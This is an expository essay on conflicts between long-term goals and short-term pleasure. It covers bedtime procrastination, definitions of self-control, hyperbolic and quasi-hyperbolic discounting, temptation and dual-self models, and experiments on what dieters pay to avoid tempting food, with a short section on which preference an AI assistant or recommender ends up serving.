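# Conflicts between long-term goals and short-term pleasure, and which preferences an AI assistant should serve

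## What a conflict between long-term and short-term preferences is

A person has a preference conflict when their wants, held at one time or at different times, favour incompatible actions. For example, a woman who has resolved to be asleep by eleven on weeknights is still on the sofa at midnight, scrolling through short videos, though she knows her alarm will go off at half past six. Nothing is keeping her up except her desire to watch the next video, which conflicts with the desire for more sleep that she has had for months.

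Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014) named this behaviour in *Bedtime procrastination* and defined it as failing to go to bed at the intended time when nothing external prevents it. They surveyed 177 adults online, excluding night-shift workers and people with sleeping disorders. The average score was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). People who put off bedtime more also felt short of sleep on more days of the week (a correlation of 0.61), and the link held after controlling for general self-regulation. Because the survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, it can't show which causes the other. Phone use plausibly contributes. *The relationship among college students' mobile phone addiction, bedtime procrastination*, which followed students over time, found that heavy phone use predicted subsequent bedtime procrastination and vice versa. It describes using the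 phone at night as instant relief that students choose over the benefits of sleep.

The woman's wish for sleep is a long-term preference, which is what a person wants when weighing consequences over months or years, usually stated away from the temptation. Her wish for the next video is a short-term preference, which is what a person wants at the moment of choice because of its immediate pleasure or relief. *A meta-analysis of financial self-control strategies* (Davydenko, Kolbuszewska and Peetz, 2021) lists other labels for the two sides, including a far-sighted planner against a myopic doer, and "shoulds" against "wants". These labels can mislead a little here, because sleep is not a chore and the difficulty lies in stopping what she is doing. *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* points out that people rate sleeping above average for enjoyment, which makes bedtime unlike the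 tax returns or laundry that people usually put off.

### Ignorance, changes of mind and trade-offs

Plenty of late nights involve no conflict. If the woman believed that six hours of sleep were enough for her, she would be mistaken about sleep, and better information could correct her. For this reason, the definition in *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* has three parts: a delay, no valid reason for it, and knowledge that it will do harm. People don't always have this knowledge in mind. Amaya (2020), a philosopher, cites evidence in the review *The Science of Self-Control* that people often breach their own standards because they don't see the act as a breach at the time. Watching one more three-minute video hardly seems like a decision against sleep. *Relationship between Problematic Smartphone Use, Sleep Quality and Bedtime Procrastination* reports a distinction from interview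 research between deliberate, unconscious and planned delay. Deliberate delay is the clear case of conflict. Planned delay involves no conflict, and unconscious delay is somewhere in between, since someone who has lost track of time might go to bed if she looked at the clock.

A change of mind is harder to tell apart from a conflict. Suppose the woman learns at a quarter to eleven that tomorrow's early meeting is off, and decides to stay up. She has no conflict to settle, because her plan changed when her reasons did. By contrast, in Amaya's example of the alarm clock, a student sets an early alarm to revise before an exam. At night, a few extra minutes in bed seem trivial, but in the morning they matter much more, and the student stays in bed. The exam is as important as it was the night before, and the bed is as comfortable as the student expected, but both rewards are now closer in time.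 This is a preference reversal, in which someone prefers a larger, later reward from afar but a smaller, sooner one when it is at hand. Economists commonly attribute it to present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now.

Amaya describes the fault in such cases as changing one's mind without a good reason, so the judgment depends largely on what counts as a good reason. Someone who saw only the scrolling could not tell whether the woman had revised her plan or failed to keep to it. It would help to know whether she had learned anything new since breakfast, whether she had foreseen the urge and hoped not to follow it, and whether she was sorry the next day. None of these facts is conclusive, but together they are usually enough to distinguish a reversal from a revision.

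Philosophers have spent more time on a related case, weakness of will, in which a person acts against her own better judgement while still holding it. At midnight the woman may think she ought to be asleep and keep scrolling anyway. Or she may by then prefer the video, in which case her midnight preference conflicts with the one she had at breakfast, and she doesn't feel divided at either time. If asked "would you rather be asleep?", a weak-willed person can truthfully say yes, but after a full reversal she would say no, and her long-term preference would show up only if someone asked earlier or later. Some theorists would say that a full reversal involves no conflict at all. Classical rational choice theory, as Amaya explains, assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the preferences a person has at that moment, so the breakfast resolution doesn't count at midnight. Whether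 it should count is a question about priority, which the definition of a conflict leaves open.

The remaining case is the simple trade-off. Amaya distinguishes self-control from ambivalence between options that seem equally good or bad, because in a case of temptation the person judges one option to be clearly better. But Hofmann and Inzlicht's encyclopedia article *Self-Regulation* (2026) counts the choice between studying for an exam and going to a networking event as a conflict of the relevant kind, although both are worthwhile. *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice* goes further and proposes that resisting temptation is a choice like any other, in which a person assigns each option a subjective value and combines the values into a decision.

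If that proposal is right, temptation needs no special mental mechanism. Temptations and trade-offs could still differ, because the proposal concerns how people arrive at a choice, while Amaya's line concerns how they judge the options. A rough behavioural sign of temptation is wanting one of the options taken away. The woman on the sofa might well be glad if the app stopped working at eleven, whereas a person torn between two good films does not wish that the cinema would withdraw one of them.

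### Self-regulation and self-control

Writers on this subject often use "self-regulation" and "self-control" interchangeably, which causes confusion when they compare results. Self-regulation is the broader term and means steering one's own thoughts, feelings and conduct toward goals. It includes setting, pursuing and revising those goals, and Hofmann and Inzlicht stress that it also happens when there is no conflict. Self-control is the part of self-regulation that deals with a temptation opposed to a goal.

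Gillebaart (2018), in *The 'Operational' Definition of Self-Control*, draws the boundary using an older model of feedback called Test-Operate-Test-Exit. A person has a standard, tests the present state against it, operates to close any gap, tests again, and exits the loop when the two match. In the bedtime case, the standard is the resolution to sleep by eleven, the test is looking at the clock at twenty past eleven, and the operation is putting the phone down and going upstairs. Gillebaart defines self-control as everything a person does in the operate phase, whether or not it takes effort.

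Taken literally, this makes self-control very broad, since people also act to close gaps when nothing tempts them. But *Resolving Two Tensions in (Neo-)Aristotelian Approaches to Self-control* finds wide agreement among philosophers and scientists that self-control requires a conflict of motives, and quotes the philosopher Al Mele to that effect. This narrower usage is more useful for questions about conflicting preferences.

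The definition should also include cases where a person doesn't have to struggle against an impulse. Suppose the woman leaves her phone to charge in the kitchen at nine, before she feels any urge to use it. Many theorists have equated self-control with the effortful inhibition of an impulse, and on their view she has regulated herself without exercising self-control. But Amaya reviews evidence that people who do well at long-term goals report fewer temptations and less effortful restraint than people who do badly. A definition that excluded steps like leaving the phone in the kitchen would therefore exclude much of what seems to help people meet their long-term goals.

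### Two definitions of self-control

The most familiar definition of self-control in psychology is favouring long-term over short-term preferences. In experiments, this means forgoing a smaller reward now for a larger one later. The definition owes much to Walter Mischel, whose "marshmallow test", part of a programme of studies that began in the 1960s, measured how long children could wait for a better treat. It is attractive because anyone can observe the behaviour. A researcher can ask whether someone would rather have $3 now or $10 in 100 days, vary the sums and delays, and work out how steeply a reward's value falls as the delay grows. The definition also has known weaknesses. Amaya mentions that a person who has to wait may begin to doubt that the larger reward will ever come, and taking the smaller one may then be sensible.

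The main rival account comes from the psychologist Kentaro Fujita and his collaborators, and is based on how a person thinks about the choice. *Construal Levels and Self-Control* (Fujita, Trope and colleagues, 2006) defines self-control as deciding and behaving in line with a high-level construal of the situation instead of a low-level one. A construal is a mental representation. A high-level construal captures the general, primary features of an event, and a low-level construal captures the local, secondary ones. At midnight, the woman can think of her choice as "looking after my health" or as "this video, which has just started", and she exercises self-control if she acts on the first. On this account, the conflict is between an abstract goal and a concrete temptation, whatever their timing.

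*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes the conflict similarly but more plainly, as one between a preference about a particular occasion and a preference about policy. Defining the conflict by timing tends to blur this distinction. One late night does the woman very little harm, and on any single evening she might be right to think the video is worth staying up for. But she objects to a life made up of such evenings, and she can see that problem only by thinking about more than tonight.

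The two accounts overlap heavily. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes an experiment in which some participants thought about why people do certain things and others about how they do them. The "why" group afterwards discounted delayed rewards less, so abstract thinking favours patience, as Fujita's theory predicts. This result doesn't settle the definition, because someone who defines self-control by timing can accept it and call abstraction a useful aid. Fujita's own wording has also moved closer to the definition based on timing. His *On conceptualizing self-control as more than the effortful inhibition of impulses* (2011) refers to advancing "distal rather than proximal motivations", and *Transcending Temptation Through Abstraction*, from the same line of work, contrasts distal goals with more immediate rewards.

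The two definitions can lead to different conclusions when a choice has no later consequences. Imagine a man who has $20 to divide between himself and a stranger. He will never meet the stranger, nobody will learn what he did, and both of them get their money immediately. He believes in sharing fairly but wants to keep all of it. Under the timing definition, this doesn't test his self-control, because neither option brings a larger reward later. Under Fujita's 2006 definition, it does, because fairness is an abstract standard and the money is a concrete temptation, so he exercises self-control if he hands over half. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, a study of brain activity during such choices, avoids the dispute by contrasting short-term pleasure with standards that are "longer-term or more abstract".

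A defender of the timing definition could answer that the man has cared about fairness for years. He has, but this answer changes the meaning of "long-term" from when the payoff arrives to how long a person has held the value. The formula that *Resolving Two Tensions* quotes as the consensus among scientists, regulating impulses in the service of "enduringly valued goals", also uses the second meaning. The two meanings usually give the same answer for sleep, diet, saving and study, so the choice between them matters little there. It matters a good deal for honesty, fairness or loyalty to a friend, and a questionnaire about dollars now and dollars later is weak evidence about how people handle those.

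### What people give up to settle a conflict

Having a long-term preference is free. Acting on it usually is not, and the price comes in several forms.

The easiest cost to see is money, which the woman might spend on a box with a timer lock for her phone or a subscription to a service that blocks the app. Effort is harder to see. If she puts the phone down by willpower alone, she bears a self-control cost, which is the effort or discomfort of resisting, even on the nights when she succeeds. *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans* (Raio and Glimcher, 2021) cites recent work that treats a lapse as a reasoned decision, in which the person weighs the benefit of holding out against its mental cost and decides that the cost is too high. One way to measure this cost is by willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to have the temptation taken away. However, Hofmann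 and Inzlicht note that people sometimes seek out effort because it makes an activity feel more meaningful.

The videos were also fun, and a strict eleven o'clock rule would prevent late evenings that the woman would have been glad of. Forgoing pleasure so often that one later regrets it is called over-restraint, or hyperopia in consumer research. In Hofmann and Inzlicht's view, good self-regulation includes the skill of enjoying a pleasure without nagging thoughts of one's other goals.

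The remaining drawback is that the person has less freedom to choose later. A commitment device is an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices, and the studies that Davydenko and colleagues pooled include savings accounts of both kinds. Some charge a penalty for early withdrawal. Others allow no early withdrawal, so the money is out of reach in an emergency as well as in a moment of weakness. The timer lock has the same drawback, because it stays shut even on a night when the woman's morning meeting is off and she has a good reason to stay up.

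People can trade one of these burdens for another, and much practical advice about self-control suggests doing so. Someone who charges their phone in the kitchen gives up a little freedom but avoids a nightly struggle to resist it. The trade is often a good one because effort is hard to sustain. Amaya reports that dieters who rely on effortful restriction have trouble keeping it up and may end up bingeing, while those who build habits do better.

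### Why an assistant has to take a side

An AI assistant or a recommendation system has to act on these preferences using evidence that its designers collect at particular moments. Gillebaart mentions the student who must resist "the binge-watching impulse fed by the Netflix algorithm". A system that learns from clicks learns what the woman on the sofa wanted at midnight, because midnight is when she clicks. A rating she gives seconds after an answer mostly records how the answer felt. If she types an instruction at breakfast to show her nothing after eleven, that records her long-term preference. But at midnight she types that she would like just one more, and the system needs a rule for which instruction counts. Obeying the latest one favours the short-term preference in this case, and if the system blends all the signals, somebody has to choose the weights. The choice of signal makes little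 difference on evenings when her preferences agree, but when they conflict, the system either plays the next video or doesn't, so its design favours one preference even if nobody who built it considered the question.

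## Formal models of the conflict and its costs

The woman on the sofa learned nothing new between breakfast and midnight, but by midnight she preferred another video to sleep. Economists have several models of how this change can happen and how much worse off it leaves her. In the oldest models, it comes from discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the further off it is.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

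In the standard model, exponential discounting, a reward worth A on arrival is worth

V = A × δ^t

when it is still t days away. The discount factor δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1, and each day of waiting removes the same proportion of the value. Suppose someone can have 6 units of enjoyment on Friday or 10 units on Saturday. If her δ is 0.9, on Friday she compares 6 with 9 and waits. A week earlier both values were smaller by the same factor, so she planned to wait then too. If her δ is 0.5, she compares 6 with 5 on Friday and takes the 6, exactly as she would have planned a week before. She is very impatient, but she has no conflict, because she never disagrees with her earlier plan.

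The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that only the exponential curve guarantees this consistency. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) illustrates his point with a curve for each reward, whose height shows the reward's value as its date approaches. Exponential curves for two rewards never cross, but curves of other shapes can, and the person changes her mind at the point where they do.

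The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued for a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here D is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and D is in days, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the thirty-first reduces it by only about 3%. Ten days before Friday, Friday's 6 is worth 0.55 and Saturday's 10 is worth 0.83, so she plans to wait. On Friday she takes the 6, because Saturday's 10 is then worth only 5. Her preference changes where the curves cross, half a day before the smaller reward arrives. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews experiments in which hyperbolas fitted the choices of people and animals better than exponential curves did. In some of these experiments, animals pecked a key whose only effect was to spare them a later choice between a small immediate meal and a larger delayed one.

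Most economists use a simpler function. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson took it from an older model of how one generation values the welfare of the next. A reward today has a weight of 1, and rewards on the following days have weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³, .... The δ stands for ordinary patience, as before. A β (beta) below 1 reduces the weight of all future rewards by the same proportion, which is present bias. Laibson called this quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it mimics the hyperbola's steep early drop and keeps most of the convenience of the exponential.

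Quasi-hyperbolic weights imitate a hyperbola imperfectly. Under them, a preference can reverse only when one of the rewards becomes immediate, because β otherwise reduces the value of both equally. But Ainslie cites reports of people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three, but who often no longer preferred the $50 when both payments were three years further off. A hyperbola can explain this change, but β can't, because neither reward was immediate. The evidence would be stronger if it didn't involve money. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out that present bias concerns when people feel pleasure or effort, which may be long before or after any payment.

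### What a person would give to bind herself

The quasi-hyperbolic model makes it easy to calculate the value of commitment. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that the person halves the value of any reward that isn't immediate but doesn't discount it further for longer delays. The rewards are again 6 on Friday or 10 on Saturday.

A few days earlier, she values Friday's reward at 0.5 × 6 = 3 and Saturday's at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she prefers to wait. On Friday, the 6 is immediate and counts in full, while Saturday's 10 still counts as 5, so she takes the 6.

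If she foresees this on Monday, she expects to end up with a reward she now values at 3 instead of one she values at 5. She would therefore give up as much as 2 units of Monday's enjoyment for an arrangement that withholds the Friday reward. She would give up as much as 4 of the 10 units if they came out of Saturday's reward, because she halves that too. The remaining 6 would leave her no worse off than the 6 on Friday. A researcher who asks how much she would sacrifice for a commitment device will get a different answer depending on when she has to make the sacrifice.

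By Friday she wants to escape, and would pay up to 1 unit immediately to swap the 5 for the 6. To stop her, a penalty must exceed 1 unit if she pays it immediately, or 2 units if she pays it on Saturday.

Strotz thought such bargains were common. In a passage that Laibson quotes, he mentions taking his own nine-month salary in twelve instalments and forgoing the interest. Laibson modelled illiquid assets, which people can't quickly turn into cash, as commitment devices. In his model, a consumer can hold some wealth in an asset that she has to start selling one period before she gets the money, and this delay is enough to stop her spending it on impulse. He calculates that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was illiquid, mostly in pensions and houses. But he acknowledges that people also buy houses to live in and join pension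 plans for the tax relief. The figure therefore measures how much commitment was available but is weak evidence of how much people wanted.

### People who foresee the reversal and people who don't

All of this assumes that she knows on Monday what she'll do on Friday. If she believes she will wait, she won't pay for a device that forces her to. Economists call people with accurate foresight sophisticated and people with none naive. Two people can have the same β, and so the same conflict, but different beliefs about what they will do.

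O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), use two examples to show that foresight helps in some situations and hurts in others. A cinema shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a person whose β is 0.5. In the first example, she has to write a report on one of these Saturdays and miss that day's film. Without present bias, she would write it in the first week. If she is naive, she compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which she counts as 2.5, and puts the report off. She does the same in the second and third weeks, so she misses the best film. If she is sophisticated, she knows in week two that if she waits, she will put the report off again in week three and miss the film worth 13. She counts that loss as 6.5, which is more than the 5 she would lose now, so she writes the report in week two.

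In the second example she has a single ticket and must choose which film to see. Without present bias, she would wait for the last. The naive person waits two weeks and then uses her ticket in the third, because 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees that she would do the same in the third week. In the second week she would therefore value waiting at half of 8, or 4, and take the film worth 5. She foresees this too, so in the first week she compares 3 now with half of 5 and sees the worst film of the four. She predicts her own behavior correctly, yet she ends up with a worse film than the naive person, who is too optimistic about hers. A commitment device would help her a great deal, and O'Donoghue and Rabin note that she would want one.

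They think real people have some of each quality. People join Christmas clubs and check into alcohol clinics, which suggests foresight, but they also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today. Partial foresight can lead people to commit too weakly or not at all. In the Friday and Saturday example, a person who believes that her β is 0.7 expects to compare 6 with 7, so she expects to wait and makes no commitment. Another who believes that it is 0.55 expects to compare 6 with 5.5 and may agree to a penalty of 0.6 to make herself wait. But her true β is 0.5, so the penalty would have to exceed 1 to work, and she will take the 6 and incur the penalty as well.

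### Menus and the cost of resisting

In these discounting models, resisting temptation does not itself make a person worse off. Suppose that Friday's treat is worth 4 instead of 6. On Friday the person compares 4 with 5 and waits. Nothing in the model makes resisting the treat unpleasant, so she would pay nothing to have it taken away.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, proposed a model in which she might pay a good deal. They divide a decision into a morning, when a person chooses a menu, and a lunchtime, when she chooses a dish from it. Going to a vegetarian restaurant, for example, is a way of choosing a menu without hamburgers. In the morning she values a menu A at

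W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where each maximum runs over everything on the menu. The number u(x) is how good dish x is for her when she has committed to it and nothing else is on offer. The number v(x) is how strongly it tempts her at lunchtime. She picks the dish with the highest u + v, a compromise between what she thinks best and what she craves. The subtracted term is the pull of the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she eats it.

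Let salad have u = 10 and v = 0, and let cake have u = 4 and v = 5.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu | She eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 0 | 10 | salad |
| Salad and cake | 10 (cake gives 9) | 5 | 5 | salad |
| Cake only | 9 | 5 | 4 | cake |

Adding cake to the menu halves the value of her lunch, even though she still eats the salad. The 5 units she loses are her self-control cost, which is the difference between the temptation values of the cake and the salad. In the morning, she would give up as much as 5 units to have the cake removed, although she knows she won't eat it.

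If the cake becomes more tempting, with v = 7, its total rises to 11 and she eats it. The menu of both dishes is then worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as cake alone, and removing the cake is worth 6 to her. In general, the value of removing the cake rises one for one with v until v reaches 6, the difference between salad and cake in u, and then stays at 6. Removing it spares her the effort of resisting when v is below 6 and keeps her from giving in when v is above 6, but someone who knew only how much she valued the removal could not tell which reason applied.

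Gul and Pesendorfer prove that their formula follows from four conditions on how a person ranks menus, three of them from standard theory. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks a menu combining the two no higher than A and no lower than B. For a person immune to temptation, the combined menu is exactly as good as A, since she can ignore everything in B. In their model, a person has both u and v all along, so the conflict is within one unchanging set of preferences rather than between a morning self and a lunchtime self.

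Set betweenness has attracted criticism because it implies that only the most tempting item on a menu matters. If the restaurant adds crisps with u = 4 and v = 4 to the salad and cake, the menu is still worth 5. This excludes a dieter who finds three temptations harder to face than one, or who can't predict which craving she will have. Gul and Pesendorfer mention both possibilities but exclude them to keep the model close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this rules out plausible forms of temptation, and offer weaker conditions. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, instead think the model is wrong because self-control weakens as the temptations on offer get stronger. A diner might then choose salad over cake, but settle for the cake when the waiter also brings out a much richer dessert. This can't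 happen in the original model, where an unchosen option can make her lunch less pleasant but can't change how she ranks the other two.

### Planners, doers and dual selves

The menu model quantifies the effort of resisting but doesn't explain where the effort comes from. Shefrin and Thaler had offered an explanation in 1978 by treating a person as an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for each period. Today's doer controls today's spending and cares about nothing else. Left alone, he would borrow against all future income and spend it at once. The planner cares about every period but can't spend or save directly, so it has to influence the doers.

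Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner and the doer to a bank owner and the loan officer he hires. The owner can impose a scoring formula, or leave the officer some discretion and try to change his incentives. Similarly, the planner can restrict the doer with a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or make spending less attractive, for instance through guilt. Guilt makes the doer spend less, but it also makes each purchase less enjoyable. A rule doesn't reduce that enjoyment, but it is hard to write one that allows for every legitimate exception. According to the later paper *Unfinished business*, Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 version of the model left important matters open, including the role of temptation itself in saving.

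In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) turned the idea into a more general model. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each living for one period. All the selves enjoy the same things, but only the long-run self cares about the future. Before each short-run self acts, the long-run self can change what it wants, but doing so reduces both selves' enjoyment. Fudenberg and Levine show that this game is equivalent to one person maximising her enjoyment over time, minus a self-control cost in each period. In the basic version, the cost depends on how much immediate enjoyment she gives up compared with the most tempting option, which is very close to the menu model.

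A model with two selves explains why some moments are better than others for making a commitment. The short-run self is indifferent between options that affect only the future, so the long-run self can choose among them with almost no effort. Deciding at the bank how much cash to withdraw for the weekend is easy because there is nothing to buy there. Once people have the cash in their pockets, resisting each purchase takes effort. This implies that people will spend more of an unexpected sum if it arrives as cash than if it arrives in a bank account, and that they will spend all of a small enough cash windfall.

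Fudenberg and Levine also differ from Gul and Pesendorfer on mental load. Experiments suggest that people resist temptation less well when their minds are busy, so Fudenberg and Levine let the cost of each further unit of effort rise with the effort already in use. Suppose the cost is the square of total effort, divided by 5. Resisting the cake takes 5 units of effort and costs 25/5 = 5, which is less than the 6 units by which she prefers salad. If she is also doing a task that takes 2 units, resisting raises her total effort from 2 to 7 and adds a cost of (49 − 4)/5 = 9. This is more than 6, so she eats the cake.

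In the early model, the short-run self cares only about the current period, so adding periods in which nothing happens changes the predictions. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) addresses this fault by giving the short-run self a little foresight. It also adds a mental resource whose level depends on recent self-control, so resisting at lunch can make it harder to resist at dinner.

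### Willpower as bargaining between successive selves

Ainslie finds these models unsatisfactory because they treat effort as a fuel that a person burns to overpower a temptation. He thinks that people who are fully aware of a temptation often resist it simply because resisting is worth more to them then. His explanation starts from the long tail of the hyperbola.

A reward of 10 that is 10 days away can have a present value of 1 under either exponential or hyperbolic discounting, if the curve is steep enough. If three more such rewards follow at ten-day intervals, exponential discounting values the series at 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001, or about 1.11, so the later rewards add little. Hyperbolic discounting values it at 1 + 0.53 + 0.36 + 0.27, or about 2.15. A person who sees tonight's choice as one of a series can therefore find the larger, later rewards more attractive than the temptation, even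 if she would give in when considering tonight alone.

This bundling can also help someone with quasi-hyperbolic preferences. Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and she faces two successive choices between 6 sooner and 10 later. If she decides both at once, the smaller rewards are worth 6 + 3 = 9 to her and the larger ones 5 + 5 = 10. Ainslie accepts that such cases exist, but objects that they presuppose a person who hardly discounts the distant future, and he thinks people have to learn that kind of patience.

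She still needs a reason not to watch the video tonight and start going to bed on time tomorrow. In Ainslie's account, she has one because she treats tonight's choice as evidence of what she will do later. If she stays up, she will be less confident that she'll go to bed on time next week, and the prospect of all those rested mornings immediately loses value. Her successive selves are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by breaking an agreement but all do better if everyone keeps it. A later self can't punish an earlier one, but it has little reason to keep the agreement after losing faith in it, and this threat can be enough to make the earlier self keep it.

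Ainslie supports this with a thought experiment about a smoker who wants to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she is certain to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, abstaining seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Abstaining is worth the effort only while her future smoking is undecided and today's choice affects what she can expect of herself.

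He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, who offered students five choices, several days apart, between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Far more students took the larger sums when they had to settle all five choices at the start than when they made them one at a time. The experimenters told a third group, who also chose one at a time, that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. This group's patience fell between that of the other two, as Ainslie would expect. But the students may also have taken the remark as a hint about which answer the experimenters wanted, so the result is only modest support. Ainslie concedes that direct evidence is hard to get, and much of his case is that his account needs fewer assumptions than its rivals. The bargaining account also makes less definite predictions. The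 woman can decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count and still keep her rule, and the discount curve doesn't determine which exceptions she will find convincing.

### Predictions that separate the models

A preference reversal alone doesn't distinguish between these models. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting was designed to produce reversals, but Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, show that their approach can reproduce the same behaviour when there are finitely many periods, and the dual-self model produces reversals too. Paying for commitment doesn't distinguish between the models either, since they all allow for it.

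The people who best distinguish the models are those who would resist temptation anyway. If present bias is the only cause of the conflict, a person pays to remove a temptation only because she expects to give in. The woman whose Friday treat is worth 4 expects to wait, so she should pay nothing. In the menu model and the dual-self model, people also pay to avoid the effort of resisting, so the diner who always eats the salad would still give up as much as 5 to get the cake off the menu. Experimenters can test this by asking people to bid to remove a temptation, then leaving it in place for some of the bidders to see whether they resist.

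A person who usually resists may still bid as insurance against an occasional lapse. In the example with 6 and 10, a lapse means a loss of 2 units, judged in advance, so someone who thinks she has a 10% chance of giving in should bid about 0.2. Effort is a more natural explanation for bids well above that level, provided that she judges her chances accurately.

A further test is to vary mental load. If mental load makes self-control harder, as Fudenberg and Levine propose, people who expect to be busy or tired should bid more to remove a temptation that they would still resist. The basic menu model has no such effect. Ainslie's account suggests looking at how secure a person's rule is. He cites a finding that Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining on that day takes little effort. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that a cigarette hardly tempts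 someone for whom smoking is out of the question, but then the strength of a temptation depends on the person's rules as well as on the cigarette.

Low bids are harder to interpret than high ones. A person may bid nothing because resisting takes her no effort, or because she wrongly expects it to take none. A naive person with severe present bias also bids nothing, then takes the 6 on Friday.

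## Laboratory experiments on what people pay to avoid temptation

Raio and Glimcher used hungry dieters and snack food to test whether resisting is a cost in itself.

### Bids from hungry dieters

The participants, mostly young adults in New York, said they were dieting to lose or maintain weight. They came to the laboratory after three or four hours without food. Each rated 20 foods for taste, health and temptation and ranked them from best to worst for their diet. The experimenters used these answers to choose one food that the person found very tempting and bad for their diet, and another that the person found healthy and easy to ignore. They then gave each participant $10 in cash.

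On each trial, the participant moved a slider to show the most she would pay, out of the $10, to swap the tempting food for the dull one for the next 30 minutes. Each bid had a 2% chance of counting. If it counted, she drew a price at random from a bag. If her bid was at least as high as the price, she paid the price and the dull food replaced the tempting one. Otherwise she kept her $10 and the tempting food stayed. Her best strategy was to bid exactly what the swap was worth to her, because with a lower bid she might miss a swap at a price she was willing to pay, and with a higher bid she might pay more than the swap was worth to her.

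Participants made their first bid before the food was in the room. Unless that bid counted, the experimenters then brought the food in, and participants bid again every two or three minutes for half an hour. If no bid counted, they spent another 30 minutes alone with the food. Most participants therefore faced the temptation they had bid to avoid, which let Raio and Glimcher see who gave in.

| Study | Participants | Added condition | Average bid | Ate the food |
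|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | none | $1.57 | 22% |
| 2 | 34 | $15 penalty for eating | $2.85 | nobody |
| 3 | 31 | stress | $3.38 | 23% |
| 4 | 31 | stress and $15 penalty | $2.74 | nobody |

The experimenters induced stress by having participants hold a forearm in ice water for three minutes before bidding. Participants in the third study bid more than twice as much as those in the first. In the fourth study, which combined the ice water with a penalty, bids were no higher than under the penalty alone. But the ice water also failed to raise participants' cortisol, a stress hormone, so that study can't show whether stress adds to the effect of a penalty. The evidence that stress increases what people will pay to avoid temptation comes mainly from one group of 31 people, with some support from a weak correlation (0.22) between how stressed people felt and how much they bid across all four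 studies.

In a fifth study, 16 dieters each bid to avoid exposure to a mildly, a moderately and a highly tempting food, for periods of between one minute and an hour. The average bids were $1.16, $2.99 and $4.96, and people bid more to avoid longer exposure. Although the study was small, its better design makes it the best evidence that the bids respond to temptation, because the same people bid on all three foods and so differences between people can't explain the pattern.

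The dollar amounts are less reliable. People in the fifth study offered about three times as much to avoid a highly tempting food as people in the first. Raio and Glimcher suggest that people in the fifth study were hungrier, or that a tempting food seems more tempting next to milder ones. If the second explanation is right, the amount people will pay to avoid a food depends partly on which other foods the experimenter asks about.

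Comparisons among the first four studies need more caution because Raio and Glimcher recruited each group separately instead of randomly assigning dieters to conditions. The groups were also small, and bids varied widely within each one, with a standard deviation about as large as the average bid.

The stakes were small too. A participant who bid a dollar too much would lose about five cents on average if that bid counted, and each bid had only a 2% chance of counting. The expected loss was therefore about a tenth of a cent, which gave participants little reason to think hard about the exact figure. Participants also knew that the study was about self-control, and Raio and Glimcher can't rule out that some bid what they thought the experimenters wanted. Everyone had also already declared a goal that the food threatened, so the averages indicate what people with such a conflict would pay to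 avoid temptation and can't be extended to people who would happily eat the crisps.

### Effort or the fear of giving in

A bid could reflect the effort of resisting, the loss a person expects if she gives in, or both. In the two studies without a penalty, dieters who ate the food had bid more than those who didn't. Either explanation fits this result, because someone who expects to give in has a reason to pay to avoid the temptation, and someone who finds resisting very hard will both pay more and give in more often.

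The studies with a penalty are more informative. None of the dieters who would lose $15 for eating the food ate it. If they had been sure the penalty would stop them, and had wanted only to avoid giving in, they should have bid nothing to avoid the temptation. They bid more than the first group, which suggests they were paying to avoid the effort of resisting.

However, effort doesn't easily explain why the bids rose. A penalty doesn't make food more tempting, so people who would have resisted anyway need no more effort than before. Only those who would otherwise have eaten, about a fifth of the first group, need more, and each of them would have had to raise her bid by almost $6 to lift the average by $1.28. Fear of a lapse is a simpler explanation. With $15 at stake, a person who thinks she has about a 9% chance of eating should pay an extra $1.28. At that rate, five or six of the 65 dieters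 who faced the penalty would have eaten, but none did. The dieters may have been too pessimistic, or willing to overpay for safety, or the two groups may have differed from the start. Raio and Glimcher accept that their task measures a total and doesn't separate its parts.

Ek and Samahita (2019) tried to separate them in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, a working paper from University College Dublin. They had 289 students in Brno watch a four-digit number that changed every three seconds for half an hour. At five random moments, the students had to type the last number they had seen, and each correct answer paid 120 Czech crowns, or about €4.70. The students then learned that they would repeat the task with a button on the screen that gave access to the internet. Pressing it would end the task and any further earnings. They could bid up to 100 crowns to remove the button, but because of a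 coin toss and a random draw, most bidders would face it anyway.

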